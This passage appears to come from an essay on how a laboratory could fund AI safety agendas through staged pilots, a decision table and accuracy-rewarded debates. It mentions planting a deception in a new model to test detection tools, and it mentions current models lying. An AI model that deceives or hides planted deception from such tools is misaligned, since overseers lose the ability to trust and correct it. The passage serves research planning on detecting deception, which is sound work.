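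6. The laboratory acts on the results as agreed and releases the money in stages. If the overseer wants to depart from the agreement, she writes down her reasons first.

For agenda A, the neutral team could plant a deception in a new model and see whether tools built for older models find it. For agenda B, researchers could train a model to be honest on easy tasks and test it on much harder ones whose answers only the neutral team knows. The agreement might then look like this.

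| A's pilot | B's pilot | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Funds A |
| Fails | Passes | Funds B |
| Passes | Passes | Holds a second debate on how to split the budget |
| Fails | Fails | Funds neither in full and considers other proposals, such as agenda C |

The second step will fail if the debaters try only to win. A debater for A would name a test that A is sure to pass, or one that nobody could finish in time. The laboratory should therefore reward debaters for forecasting the pilots accurately and not for the judge's verdict. A debater could still propose an easy test because its result is easy to forecast, so the overseer has to reject such tests in the third step.

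The laboratory should leave Agenda D out of this contest because a six-month pilot would reveal little about it. Agenda D should instead compete for a separate budget with a longer commitment. No pilot can measure how much current models' lies matter compared with dangers from later models. The overseer has to make that judgment herself, and she should write it down before the pilots finish so that she can't adjust it to fit the results.
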